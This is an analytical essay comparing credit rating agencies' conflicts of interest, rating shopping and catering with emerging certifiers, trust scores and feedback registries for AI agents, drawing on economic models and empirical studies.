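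Some experimental evidence also suggests that people can use an imperfect grade. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could rely on their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons.

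When three of the ten systems were lemons, participants who saw the label got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten than those who didn't. With six lemons, the gain was about 0.8. Participants who saw the label chose better systems but did not delegate more often. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In that market, four systems had a high label and three of those were lemons, so a system picked at random from the four would be right only about a third of the time. Participants would have done better to decide for themselves, but they still delegated too much. Another group had full information about the systems and could identify a good one with certainty, but delegated only 58% of their decisions.

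The experiment supports the claim that a rough but honest grade can help. It doesn't test whether grades would stay honest when graders have clients to please, because the researchers set the labels themselves.

*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends credit ratings even though they came from firms with clients to please. American households own less than 7% of corporate bonds directly and hold the rest through funds, insurers and other institutions. Ratings help these institutions judge bonds, and help households and regulators judge the institutions. Because the issuer pays, the agency can publish its rating for everyone, and investors, journalists and academics can criticise it. Agencies also have a reputation to protect, because they know that every boom ends and that investigators will then examine their work.

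Mandel reports that even in the worst period, mortgage securities and CDOs with higher Moody's and S&P ratings in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years than those with lower ratings. The ranking held, but an investor choosing between an AAA mortgage security and an AAA corporate bond saw the same letters on both. Mandel argues that agencies can reasonably be expected to rank risks only within a sector, but also praises ratings as "a global standard of comparison". These positions are hard to defend together. The argument from reputation has a similar difficulty, because Mandel thinks it unfair to judge agencies by how their ratings perform and would judge them by whether they follow their published methods.

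Mandel accepts that issuer-pays creates some bias but calls it partly self-correcting, citing research in which investors demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. In the worked example, this correction does protect buyers, who stop losing money when they correctly lower their offer from 92 to 71. But it also cuts the safe vendor's profit from 22 to about 1, which hurts the vendors that the grade was supposed to keep in the market.

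Mandel would extend the issuer-pays model to other products, and points to UL, an American firm that charges manufacturers to certify the safety of electrical goods. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, the economists Harold Cole and Thomas Cooley also think ratings have value no matter who pays for them. They worry more about regulators' reliance on ratings, which also concerns Partnoy.

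### The case that grades mislead

Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, calls ratings "enormously important" but thinks they have "little or no informational value". Partnoy thinks credit rating agencies prosper mainly because laws and rules refer to ratings, which makes a rating a "regulatory license" that an issuer needs whether or not it is accurate. The usual explanation is that agencies prosper because investors trust their information.

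In the worked example, suppose a grader gives an A to 90% of safe agents and 90% of unsafe ones. An agent with an A is then worth 60, the same as it was worth without a grade. But if hospitals may buy only agents with an A, every vendor that wants to sell to hospitals will pay for one. The grader could be very profitable, but its profits would not be evidence that its grades were any good.

Defenders of the agencies reply that ratings track defaults, and the record on corporate bonds supports them. Partnoy accepts the correlation but thinks anyone with a financial data subscription and a basic knowledge of company accounts could match it by following market prices and the news. Partnoy judges a rating by whether it adds anything to what investors already know. In earlier work, Partnoy and two co-authors found that the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults,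 reflected new information much faster than ratings did.

This test is demanding, perhaps too demanding. A pension fund with two thousand bonds may find a summary useful even if a diligent analyst could have found everything in it. But the argument is strong for large investors with their own analysts, and Partnoy was criticising how rating models handled correlation in CDOs before the 2007 collapse.

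The argument is weaker for AI agents in one way, because no market prices their risk. A small company that wants an agent for customer support may have little to go on except the vendor's claims, so it could learn something new even from a mediocre grade. The argument is stronger in another way, because a company may never discover that its agent leaked a file or favoured the wrong supplier, whereas a bond default is a public event with a date. Uninformative grades for agents could therefore last longer than uninformative bond ratings.

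Partnoy also warns that once institutions have built their routines around a rating, it is hard for them to stop using it. This conflicts directly with the Digital Trust Council's proposal. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that buyers may not care about certificates, so they want to write them into procurement rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation. They cite SOC 2, a data security audit that became nearly compulsory because large customers began to insist on it. This is a sensible way to get people to use a certificate, but it is also close to Partnoy's account of how credit ratings became valuable without being informative.

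### The case for grades on conditions

Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, compares firms that check AI systems with the auditors and credit rating agencies of financial markets. In this literature, a gatekeeper is a private party whose approval others rely on. The traditional theory is that an auditor with many clients will not risk its reputation for one client's fee. Critics argue that this can fail if outsiders never learn of the auditor's mistakes, if one client brings in too much of the revenue, or if the auditor also sells consulting to the company it checks.

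Langenbucher thinks the theory fits AI gatekeepers even less well. Financial auditors use terms with settled meanings, such as "going concern" for a business that can keep operating, while experts still argue over what "fairness" and "explainability" mean in an AI system. The laws are new and often vague. New firms also have no reputation to lose, and for them, Langenbucher writes, "it might be rational to be a captured, rather than a strict auditor". AIUC is one of these new firms, though its insurance business is meant to put money at stake in place of a reputation. The big accounting firms have reputations, but they earned them on other work, and many also sell consulting.

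Langenbucher proposes to publish test methods and standards in full, and to give each product only a compact certificate or score. How a particular company passed would stay confidential to protect its trade secrets. The public could find out what a certificate covers, developers could prepare for the tests, and policymakers and competing gatekeepers could improve them. Langenbucher admits that gatekeepers would lose some of the commercial value of their methods and that the field might settle on poor standards too early, but still prefers this to opaque certificates whose failures nobody can identify. Langenbucher also proposes accreditation and independence rules, and prefers these to strict liability, partly because people tend to assume a certificate covers more than the gatekeeper checked.

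The paper is mainly about compliance with AI laws, but the same arrangement would suit agent trust scores. RiskRubric is already fairly close to it because its weights are public, while Hood's AGTP-TRUST draft is further away because it lets issuers keep their formulas private.

Publishing the method is probably necessary but not enough. A buyer in the worked example needs to know whether 10% or 50% of unsafe agents get an A, and a description of the tests does not provide that number. To measure it, someone has to track graded agents after deployment and count the failures. Vendors can also prepare an agent for a published test without making it safer.

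### Where the views part

The three views disagree less about payment than they seem to. Mandel defends issuer-pays, but Partnoy's main complaint would apply no matter who paid, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a certifier with no conflict of interest but don't propose who should fund it. In the worked example, who pays matters only if it changes how many unsafe agents get an A.

A vendor's freedom to choose its grader could have the same effect. Mandel thinks bond buyers largely prevent this by insisting on ratings from more than one agency. Langenbucher expects some new firms to win clients by being lenient, and buyers of AI agents do not yet routinely ask for two grades.

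Both disputes depend on whether anyone can measure an agent's safety well enough to grade it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that current tests focus too much on models before release and too little on systems in use, but that companies already hold enough evidence for a basic certificate. Langenbucher is more doubtful because experts have not agreed on what to measure. If graders cannot tell safe agents from unsafe ones, an honest grader's ratings will be no more accurate than those of a captured one.

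Papakonstantinou and colleagues want institutions to act on certificates, while Partnoy wants them to stop relying on ratings. Both could be right at different times, since grades have no effect until someone uses them, but once everyone has to use them, they can sell even if they are inaccurate.

The three views also differ on how people respond to ratings. Mandel expects investors to notice inflated ratings and adjust for them, while Langenbucher expects the public to mistake a narrow certificate for a general endorsement. Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues fell in between. They avoided systems with a bad label but trusted a good label too much when most systems were low-quality.

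Finally, they disagree about whether reform can repair a bad rating system. Partnoy thinks the American reforms after 2008 achieved little or nothing, and Mandel sees no clearly better alternative to having issuers pay for their ratings. Langenbucher puts more hope in rules that apply before a gatekeeper starts work. Such rules are still possible for agents because few institutions depend on agent grades yet.

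## Does it matter who pays for the grade?

Economists have a fairly precise theory of when payment distorts a credit rating, and bond data going back to the 1970s to test it on. The data show that having issuers pay for ratings had a real but modest effect on corporate ratings, and that raters paid by investors have conflicts of interest too. There is almost no evidence yet on paid graders of AI agents, but there is a large real-world trial of a system in which anyone can post feedback and no grader collects a fee.

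### Why the fee pulls on the rating

An agency that rates a mortgage security typically collects its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. The issuer sees the proposed grade first and can reject it, so a strict grade can immediately cost the agency its fee. A lenient grade hurts the agency only if the security defaults, perhaps years later, and investors blame the agency rather than the economy.

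Large clients add to the pressure. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that SEC examiners found 12 arrangers (the banks that put deals together) brought 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in their sample, and 11 brought 92% of the CDO deals. An agency that annoyed one of these banks risked losing the fees on that bank's later deals too.

The agencies answered that committees decided their ratings, their fees followed fixed schedules, and they kept analysts apart from the sales side. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* reports that in 2003 the SEC accepted that such policies dealt with the conflict. In 2008, SEC examiners found that some agencies had broken their own policies by letting people who worked on ratings join discussions about fees.

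The pressure continued after the crisis. In August 2017, S&P was rating a security backed by jumbo mortgages, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Over five days, S&P's commercial staff tried several times to pressure the analysts responsible for the rating, according to the SEC's (2022) order charging the firm. The case is good evidence that commercial staff pressure analysts, but one case can't show how often they succeed.

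### When inflation pays

Bolton and colleagues modeled this conflict. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with some probability. The agency gets a private signal about which kind it is, and the signal is right more often than not. The agency then shows the issuer a proposed rating and is paid only if the issuer buys that rating. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns no fee when it honestly rates an investment as bad.

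Reputation pulls the other way. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors find out whether the agency believed its own rating. If it did not, they ignore everything it publishes from then on. After a bad signal, the agency therefore inflates the rating when

fee > chance of exposure × value of its future business.

Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and the agency's future business is worth $10 million. An agency that gives a good rating after a bad signal has a 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% chance of being exposed. The lie therefore costs it $1.8 million on average, so it will lie for any fee above that.

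How much an issuer would pay for an inflated rating depends on who reads it. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and disregard ratings they expect to be inflated, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. Trusting investors may have reasons to do so. A fund manager, for example, may have little personal stake in the returns, or may be allowed to buy only highly rated bonds.

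Suppose that an issuer without a rating could sell one unit to every investor and earn $10.5 million. With a good rating, it could sell two units to each trusting investor, which would earn $15 million if everyone were trusting. (These figures are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.)

| Trusting investors | Issuer's revenue with an inflated rating | Most it would pay for the rating | Agency's choice |
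|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $11.25 million | $0.75 million | Honest |
| 80% | $12 million | $1.5 million | Honest |
| 85% | $12.75 million | $2.25 million | Inflates |
| 90% | $13.5 million | $3 million | Inflates |

The switch comes at 82%, where the highest possible fee equals the expected cost of $1.8 million. Above that point the agency gives every investment a good rating, so the rating carries no information.

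Booms make inflating ratings more attractive because more investors are trusting and fewer bad investments default and expose the agency. Near the end of a boom, the agency also has less future business to protect. Bolton and colleagues show this last effect in a two-period version of the model, where future business consists of fees like today's, so the size of the fee cancels out. With an 18% chance of exposure, the agency stays honest only if its future business is worth more than 5.6 times today's fee. If only 5% of bad investments default, the chance of exposure falls to 4.5% and the future business has to be worth 22 times the fee. S&P's surge of new ratings in the first week of July 2007 fits this pattern, although nobody has proved the motive.

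Mandel argues that a certifier's fee should be large enough to give the certifier a reputation worth protecting. In the two-period version of the model, larger fees do not help, because they raise the temptation to cheat and the value of the certifier's reputation in the same proportion.

Two findings that Bolton and colleagues cite fit the model. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, mortgage securities from large issuers lost more value than those from small issuers. If an agency rated more of an issuer's deals than a rival agency did in one half-year, it was less likely to be the first to downgrade that issuer's securities in the next. But large issuers may also have sold worse loans for reasons unrelated to their influence over the agencies.

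The model's least realistic assumption is that investors can always tell a lie from a mistake once an investment defaults. Bolton and colleagues call it "somewhat extreme". In practice the two look much alike, so the threat to an agency's reputation is probably weaker than in the model. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issued 95.1% of the world's outstanding bond ratings in 2019, according to Bush, a far milder outcome than the punishment investors impose in the model.

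In the model, the problem also comes more from making the fee depend on the result than from who pays it. In 2008 the three agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay upfront for the initial analysis, whatever the result. In the model, this removes the reward for an inflated rating, but it also gives the agency less reason to do careful work, since it already has the money. A repeat client can still reward leniency by coming back.

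### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors for its corporate ratings until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A change in the economy or in the bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings, so the fee is a likely cause of S&P's increase.

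The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings lowered interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was strongest, which Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) measured by a high expected fee or low credit quality. This pattern is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised the other ratings too.

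Higher ratings may still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same period differently. It finds that after the switch to issuer-pay, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and more timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. Where issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies also went on to earn higher profits. The paper suggests this is because paying issuers share private information, some of which is good news.

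Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency can learn more from a client and also rate it too generously. But private information helps only if the agency uses it well. Moody's did not verify the loan data behind its mortgage ratings, so its access to issuers helped less with those ratings than with ratings of ordinary corporate bonds.

A fifth of a rating category is also tiny compared with the fall from AAA to junk. Brookings' *A Real Fix for Credit Ratings* argues that issuer-pays cannot explain a sudden boom and collapse because it had been in use for more than 40 years. (Brookings disclosed only later that Ann Rutledge, an author of the paper, was a founder of a rating agency that had applied for NRSRO status.) The objection works against the claim that issuer-pays was the whole cause, but it is weaker against Bolton and colleagues' model, in which the same fee can be harmless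 for decades and then corrupt ratings in a boom.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, examines a period when the issuer-pay incentive was missing. From July 2007 to June 2009 there were almost no new subprime securities to rate, so S&P could not win new fees in that market by keeping its old ratings high. In April 2008 analysts at the bank UBS, where Lucas wrote some of the forecasts, predicted that 292 of 400 subprime bonds would lose principal, and more than 292 eventually did. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA.

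Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, and that decades of easy fees had given the firm little reason to develop it. The test does not remove every commercial motive, because the banks behind those bonds could offer S&P other business, and each downgrade drew attention to an earlier mistake. Still, the result is a good warning to anyone designing a grader that making it independent does not make it competent.

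### When investors pay

Egan-Jones is a small American rating agency that sold its ratings to investors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) examines what happens when an investor-paid agency starts rating the same companies as an issuer-paid one. It covers 588 companies that S&P already rated and that Egan-Jones began to cover between 1999 and 2011, with about 12,000 observations.

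Xia judged S&P's ratings by comparing them with default probabilities from a standard financial model. The two were only weakly related before Egan-Jones arrived. Afterwards, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to credit risk, according to the CFA Institute's (2014) digest. Market prices are a second test of whether a rating contains new information. After Egan-Jones arrived, the market reacted more strongly in the three days around an S&P downgrade, but it showed no significant reaction to upgrades.

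S&P seems to have become more careful only where Egan-Jones gave the lower rating, as one would expect if S&P feared looking lenient next to a stricter rival. This counts against another possible explanation, that Egan-Jones began covering companies just as investors were growing nervous about them, when S&P might have become more careful anyway. Companies seem to have responded to Egan-Jones too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* (Li, 2025) found that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies.

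*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or lower. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer large downgrades, but it also reversed those changes more often. Its main value may have been as a check on the other agencies.

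Such a check is hard to finance because people can benefit from it without paying. Free copying of ratings helped to end investor payment around 1970, and even investors who never see a rating can learn from prices after subscribers have traded. The companies and investors that benefited from Egan-Jones's effect on S&P did not have to buy anything from Egan-Jones. By 2011, Bush reports, issuers were paying for 99% of outstanding ratings from recognised agencies.

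Investors also have their own interests. According to Mandel, a buyer wants a cautious rating at first, because that makes the bond cheaper, but after buying it wants the agency to be slow to downgrade it. Insurance companies have another reason to want high ratings, because American rules required them to hold $4.60 of capital for every $100 of BB bonds but only $1.30 for BBB bonds.

Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, looked for signs that Egan-Jones catered to insurers' wish for bonds with high income and low capital requirements. Among otherwise similar corporate bonds from 2013 to 2015, Egan-Jones gave better ratings to those that paid more interest, especially near the border between junk and investment grade. Moody's ratings did not have this pattern. Egan-Jones may have disagreed with the market about these bonds, but the finding casts doubt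 on the idea that having investors pay for ratings removes the conflict of interest.

The firm's conduct has not helped its case either. The SEC (2013) announced a settlement over false statements in the firm's application for NRSRO status, where it claimed to have rated asset-backed and government securities since 1995. The SEC (2022) later charged the firm and its founder, Sean Egan, who had helped decide a client's rating in 2019 while also involved in marketing to that client. Investment Executive reported that the firm had also kept rating a company that supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the previous fiscal year. If a rated company was paying that much, the firm was not entirely investor-paid.

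Egan-Jones now has a large business rating private credit, or loans that do not trade on public markets. According to Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, it issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is roughly one rating per analyst every two working days. Egan defends the business and compares the firm to Tesla.

### The same conflicts among graders of agents

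Some of the funding sources for graders of AI agents are public, but the effects of that funding on grades are not. There seems to be no documented case yet of a grader changing an agent's grade to please a client. The last column of this table is therefore inferred from credit ratings and from the graders' incentives.

| Arrangement | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor pays for a certificate (AIUC-1) | The vendor is the auditor's client, and the auditor reviews it every year | An auditor may pass a weak agent to keep the client |
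| The certifier also offers insurance (AIUC) | One company writes the standard, tests agents and offers cover | Standards may loosen where other insurers bear the losses |
| The grader sells security services (Adversa AI) | It sells testing and protection to companies that build and run agents | It may go easy on customers and be harsh on prospects |
| Industry sponsors pay (RiskRubric) | Technology companies fund it, and the head of a scanner firm co-wrote a concept paper | The method may favour what sponsors and scanner firms do well |
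| Businesses that read the scores pay (Experian) | Experian markets its registry to businesses that deal with agents | Scores may suit merchants at the expense of users |

AIUC-1 most closely resembles the model of Bolton and colleagues. If a vendor owes the audit fee whether it passes or fails, the auditor earns nothing extra directly from a pass. But a vendor that fails has little reason to return for next year's review, so the auditor's later income may still depend on the result.

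Failures of AI agents can also go unnoticed, which has the same effect in the model as a boom because it makes exposure less likely. But a young certifier in a growing market may expect far more business in future than it has today, which gives it a reason to protect that future business. Langenbucher's worry about graders without a reputation is strongest for those that may not survive long enough to collect future fees.

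Insurance may encourage honest testing, as AIUC's founders argue, but an insurer can cover a risky agent at a higher premium. The insurer and the vendor would then know the agent was risky, while the public would see the same certificate a safer agent gets. To prevent this, AIUC would have to keep its pass mark independent of what an insurer is willing to cover.

A grader that sells security services has a conflict of interest like that of credit rating agencies. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from its analytics business in 2015, and it treats the analytics revenue as a continuing source of conflict. After the Enron scandal, American law severely restricted auditors' sales of other services to their audit clients. The schemes for agents do not appear to have a comparable restriction.

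Charging vendors to display their grades would be another problem. Suppose a grader publishes all its grades for free but charges vendors to use them in advertisements. No vendor will pay to advertise a D, so the grader earns more when it gives more high grades. A promise that "vendors do not pay to be graded" would therefore be too weak to ensure independence.

### Feedback with no paid grader

A public feedback system could avoid these conflicts, since it has no grader for a vendor to pay. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard with public registries for agents, puts this idea into practice. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,473 agent registrations and about 155,000 pieces of feedback from three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, covering the period from the standard's launch there in early 2026 until May 13. The third registry,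 for independent checks of an agent's work, had no confirmed deployment on these blockchains during that time.

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions a score must meet before anyone can use it as a signal of trust, and the feedback registry met none of them.

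1. **The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** Reviewers used one number field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even within a single label, "review", some people scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

2. **A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the score at will.** The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the field accepts enormous numbers. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. A limit of 100 on each rating would stop this trick, but most agents have so few ratings that five or fewer perfect scores would still lift them to 90.

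3. **Each rating must come from a real interaction.** At least 98.7% of the feedback on every chain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the relevant kind to anyone.

4. **Faking the score must cost more than the faker can gain.** The median agent needed one fake rating to reach 90, at a cost of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, which is 259 times the cost of the fake.

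The ratio makes the fourth result look more dramatic than it is, because 70 cents is not much to steal. But the result shows that the system had no financial barrier against manipulation, and a fake rating would cost the same if agents began to handle larger sums.

Xiong and colleagues checked whether people were already manipulating scores by tracing where each reviewer's account first got its money. They flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same funder as a probable Sybil group, meaning many identities controlled by one party.

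| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking a score of 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A shared funder does not prove fraud. A platform that sets up accounts for its customers could make strangers look connected, and an automated service that checks thousands of agents could look like a campaign. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cautiously describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate" campaigns. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and reused the same labels as they moved from agent to agent, so it is hard to believe that most of these reviewers were independent customers.

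Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Removing the flagged feedback affected Ethereum much less than the other two chains, since most rated agents there kept some feedback. Posting on Ethereum costs more, which may have discouraged mass reviews, though five cents per post is still a weak deterrent.

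ERC-8004's designers never intended the raw average as a trust score. They warn in the specification that it is vulnerable to fake identities, and they expect separate services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these reviewer ratings did not yet exist. They recommend that each piece of feedback refer to a real payment or task, which would help. But a vendor could still pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back, so the payment would also need to include a cost that the vendor cannot recover.

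Whoever builds the missing layer will be a grader, because they will decide which reviewers count. The company Helixa already ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base. Such a service needs revenue, which again raises the question of who pays.

Zhang and colleagues propose a system, AgentValve, to limit losses without a public score. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if the links between payer and payee have enough unused trust to cover it. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a fraudster's group, the group can put no more than $20 of their clients' money at risk at any time, however many identities it invents. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. But a new provider must still pay a fee to get its first link, which comes from one of a set of trusted members.

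## What happens when vendors can choose among graders?

A vendor can get an inflated grade even if every grader is honest, by asking several graders for an opinion and publishing the most favourable one. Economists call this rating shopping. In rating catering, a grader instead loosens its standards to match a rival or keep a client. Both depend on the vendor having a choice, so more competition between graders could make grades worse. It could also make them better if new graders try to win buyers' confidence by being stricter, which has happened at least once in credit ratings.

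### The best of several honest grades

Suppose an agent deserves a score of 70 out of 100, and a B starts at 75. Every grader is right on average, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the graders' errors are independent.

One grader gives the agent a B only if the grader's error is at least +5, which happens 16% of the time. If the vendor asks three graders, it fails to get a B only when all three score the agent below 75. The chance of that is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 60%, so the vendor gets at least one B about 40% of the time.

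| Graders asked | Chance of at least one B | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 70.0 |
| 2 | 29% | 72.8 |
| 3 | 40% | 74.2 |
| 5 | 58% | 75.8 |
| 10 | 82% | 77.7 |

A buyer who knew that the vendor had asked three graders could correct for this by subtracting about four points. But the buyer usually sees one grade and doesn't know how many others there were. Vendors also differ in how many grades they can afford. If this agent's vendor asks ten graders, the agent's best score will beat the only score of a better agent, one that deserves 75, about two times in three.

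The more graders disagree, the more a vendor can gain by shopping among them. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) summarises a model of this effect in credit ratings by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp. In the model, agencies honestly report unbiased estimates, and the issuer sees several before choosing which to publish. If the asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little from a second opinion. If it is complex, their estimates differ more, and the highest is well above the asset's true quality. Published ratings are then too high on average, although no agency is biased, and investors who don't allow for the selection overpay.

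In the example, a more complex agent would mean a larger standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of a grader's error | Chance of a B from one grader | Chance of a B from the best of three | Expected best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.6% | 2% | 71.7 |
| 5 points | 16% | 40% | 74.2 |
| 10 points | 31% | 67% | 78.5 |

AI agents probably belong near the bottom of this table. Their graders have no agreed tests, and an agent can behave differently from one task to the next.

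### Shopping or catering in mortgage securities

If issuers shopped for ratings before 2007, securities with only one published rating should have done worse than the rest, because a missing second rating may mean another agency was less generous. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 structured finance tranches, using ratings as of January 2008.

After controlling for the year and the type of security, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more ratings, as the theory predicts. Among tranches that started at AAA, the difference was 13.8 points. The raw figures show the opposite pattern, with agencies downgrading 13% of tranches with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. But tranches with more ratings also came from different years and contained different loans.

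S&P had rated about 70% of the tranches that were rated by only one agency. Its model for CDOs made of corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries default independently of each other. Analysts at the bank Wachovia linked this generous assumption to S&P's large share of that market. In December 2005 S&P updated its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals on watch. Fourteen of those deals were rated only by S&P.

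This is decent evidence that some issuers shopped for ratings, but shopping can't explain much of the collapse. Only 6% of the tranches had a single rating, and about three quarters of those were ordinary mortgage securities. Fewer than 1% of CDO tranches had a single rating, even though they were more complex and should have tempted issuers more. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that a second rating doesn't guarantee against pressure, because an issuer can threaten to drop either agency until both give way.

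*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examines competitive pressure on the rating agencies in the market for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The bank arranging a CDO talked to analysts at both Moody's and S&P while it designed the deal, and it could tell one agency what the other would accept. If an agency refused to give the rating the bank wanted, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the unwelcome opinion secret. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he was able to refuse only one deal, and that the banker then got the AAA ratings from another agency.

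Griffin and colleagues examined 2,790 CDOs. Investors accepted lower yields on AAA tranches rated by both agencies, evidently because they took the second rating as extra assurance. But these tranches later performed worse than those rated by only one agency. If the agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had merely shopped for favorable ratings, the tranches that passed both agencies' tests should have performed better.

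For 716 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues also had each agency's model assumptions. The agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30% on average, and their default correlations by 57%. In a common model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by about 10%. But the two agencies usually published AAA ratings on tranches of the same size.

Moody's and S&P narrowed the differences between their ratings by making adjustments outside their models. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P allowed one 7% larger than its own model's result. When S&P's assumptions about the loans were 10% more lenient, Moody's increased the AAA tranche it allowed by 3.5%.

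Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades later, and the agency that had originally thought a deal riskier tended to downgrade it further. If the agencies had good reasons for their adjustments, such as information about the deals that their models left out, the adjusted deals should have held up well. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies were catering. They acknowledge that their regressions only approximate how the agencies influenced each other, but the later downgrades are hard to explain if the adjustments were sound.

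The two studies conflict less than their results on single ratings suggest. Most of the single-rated tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data were mortgage securities, and the data end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Issuers may have shopped for ratings on some ordinary mortgage securities, while agencies catered to the banks that arranged CDOs.

Buyers can detect shopping more easily than catering, because shopping leaves a rating missing, while catering produces two matching ratings that seem to confirm each other. A rule requiring vendors to disclose every grade they commission would therefore expose shopping but could miss catering.

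The pattern may also change once people know about it. Owlett (2016), a student thesis, repeated the CDO analysis on deals issued after the crisis. It found many more deals with a single rating, and this time the deals with two ratings had fewer downgrades. The thesis is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the number of ratings as a fixed sign of quality.

### What happened when a new agency arrived

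Fitch was a small competitor to Moody's and S&P until the late 1990s. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but the share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded to the competition.

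Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and matched bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low. That ratio fell to 2.2 where Fitch's share was high.

Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P between them rated practically every bond that Fitch did, so companies were not replacing one agency with another. Becker and Milbourn find the results consistent with agencies caring less about their reputations because they had less future business to protect, as in the model of Bolton and colleagues.

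However, Fitch did not choose its industries at random. Becker and Milbourn tested several alternative explanations, including that Fitch grew where defaults were harder to predict, but company accounts predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, then controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The claim that Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings is therefore in doubt.

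The evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers country ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, even though DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient.

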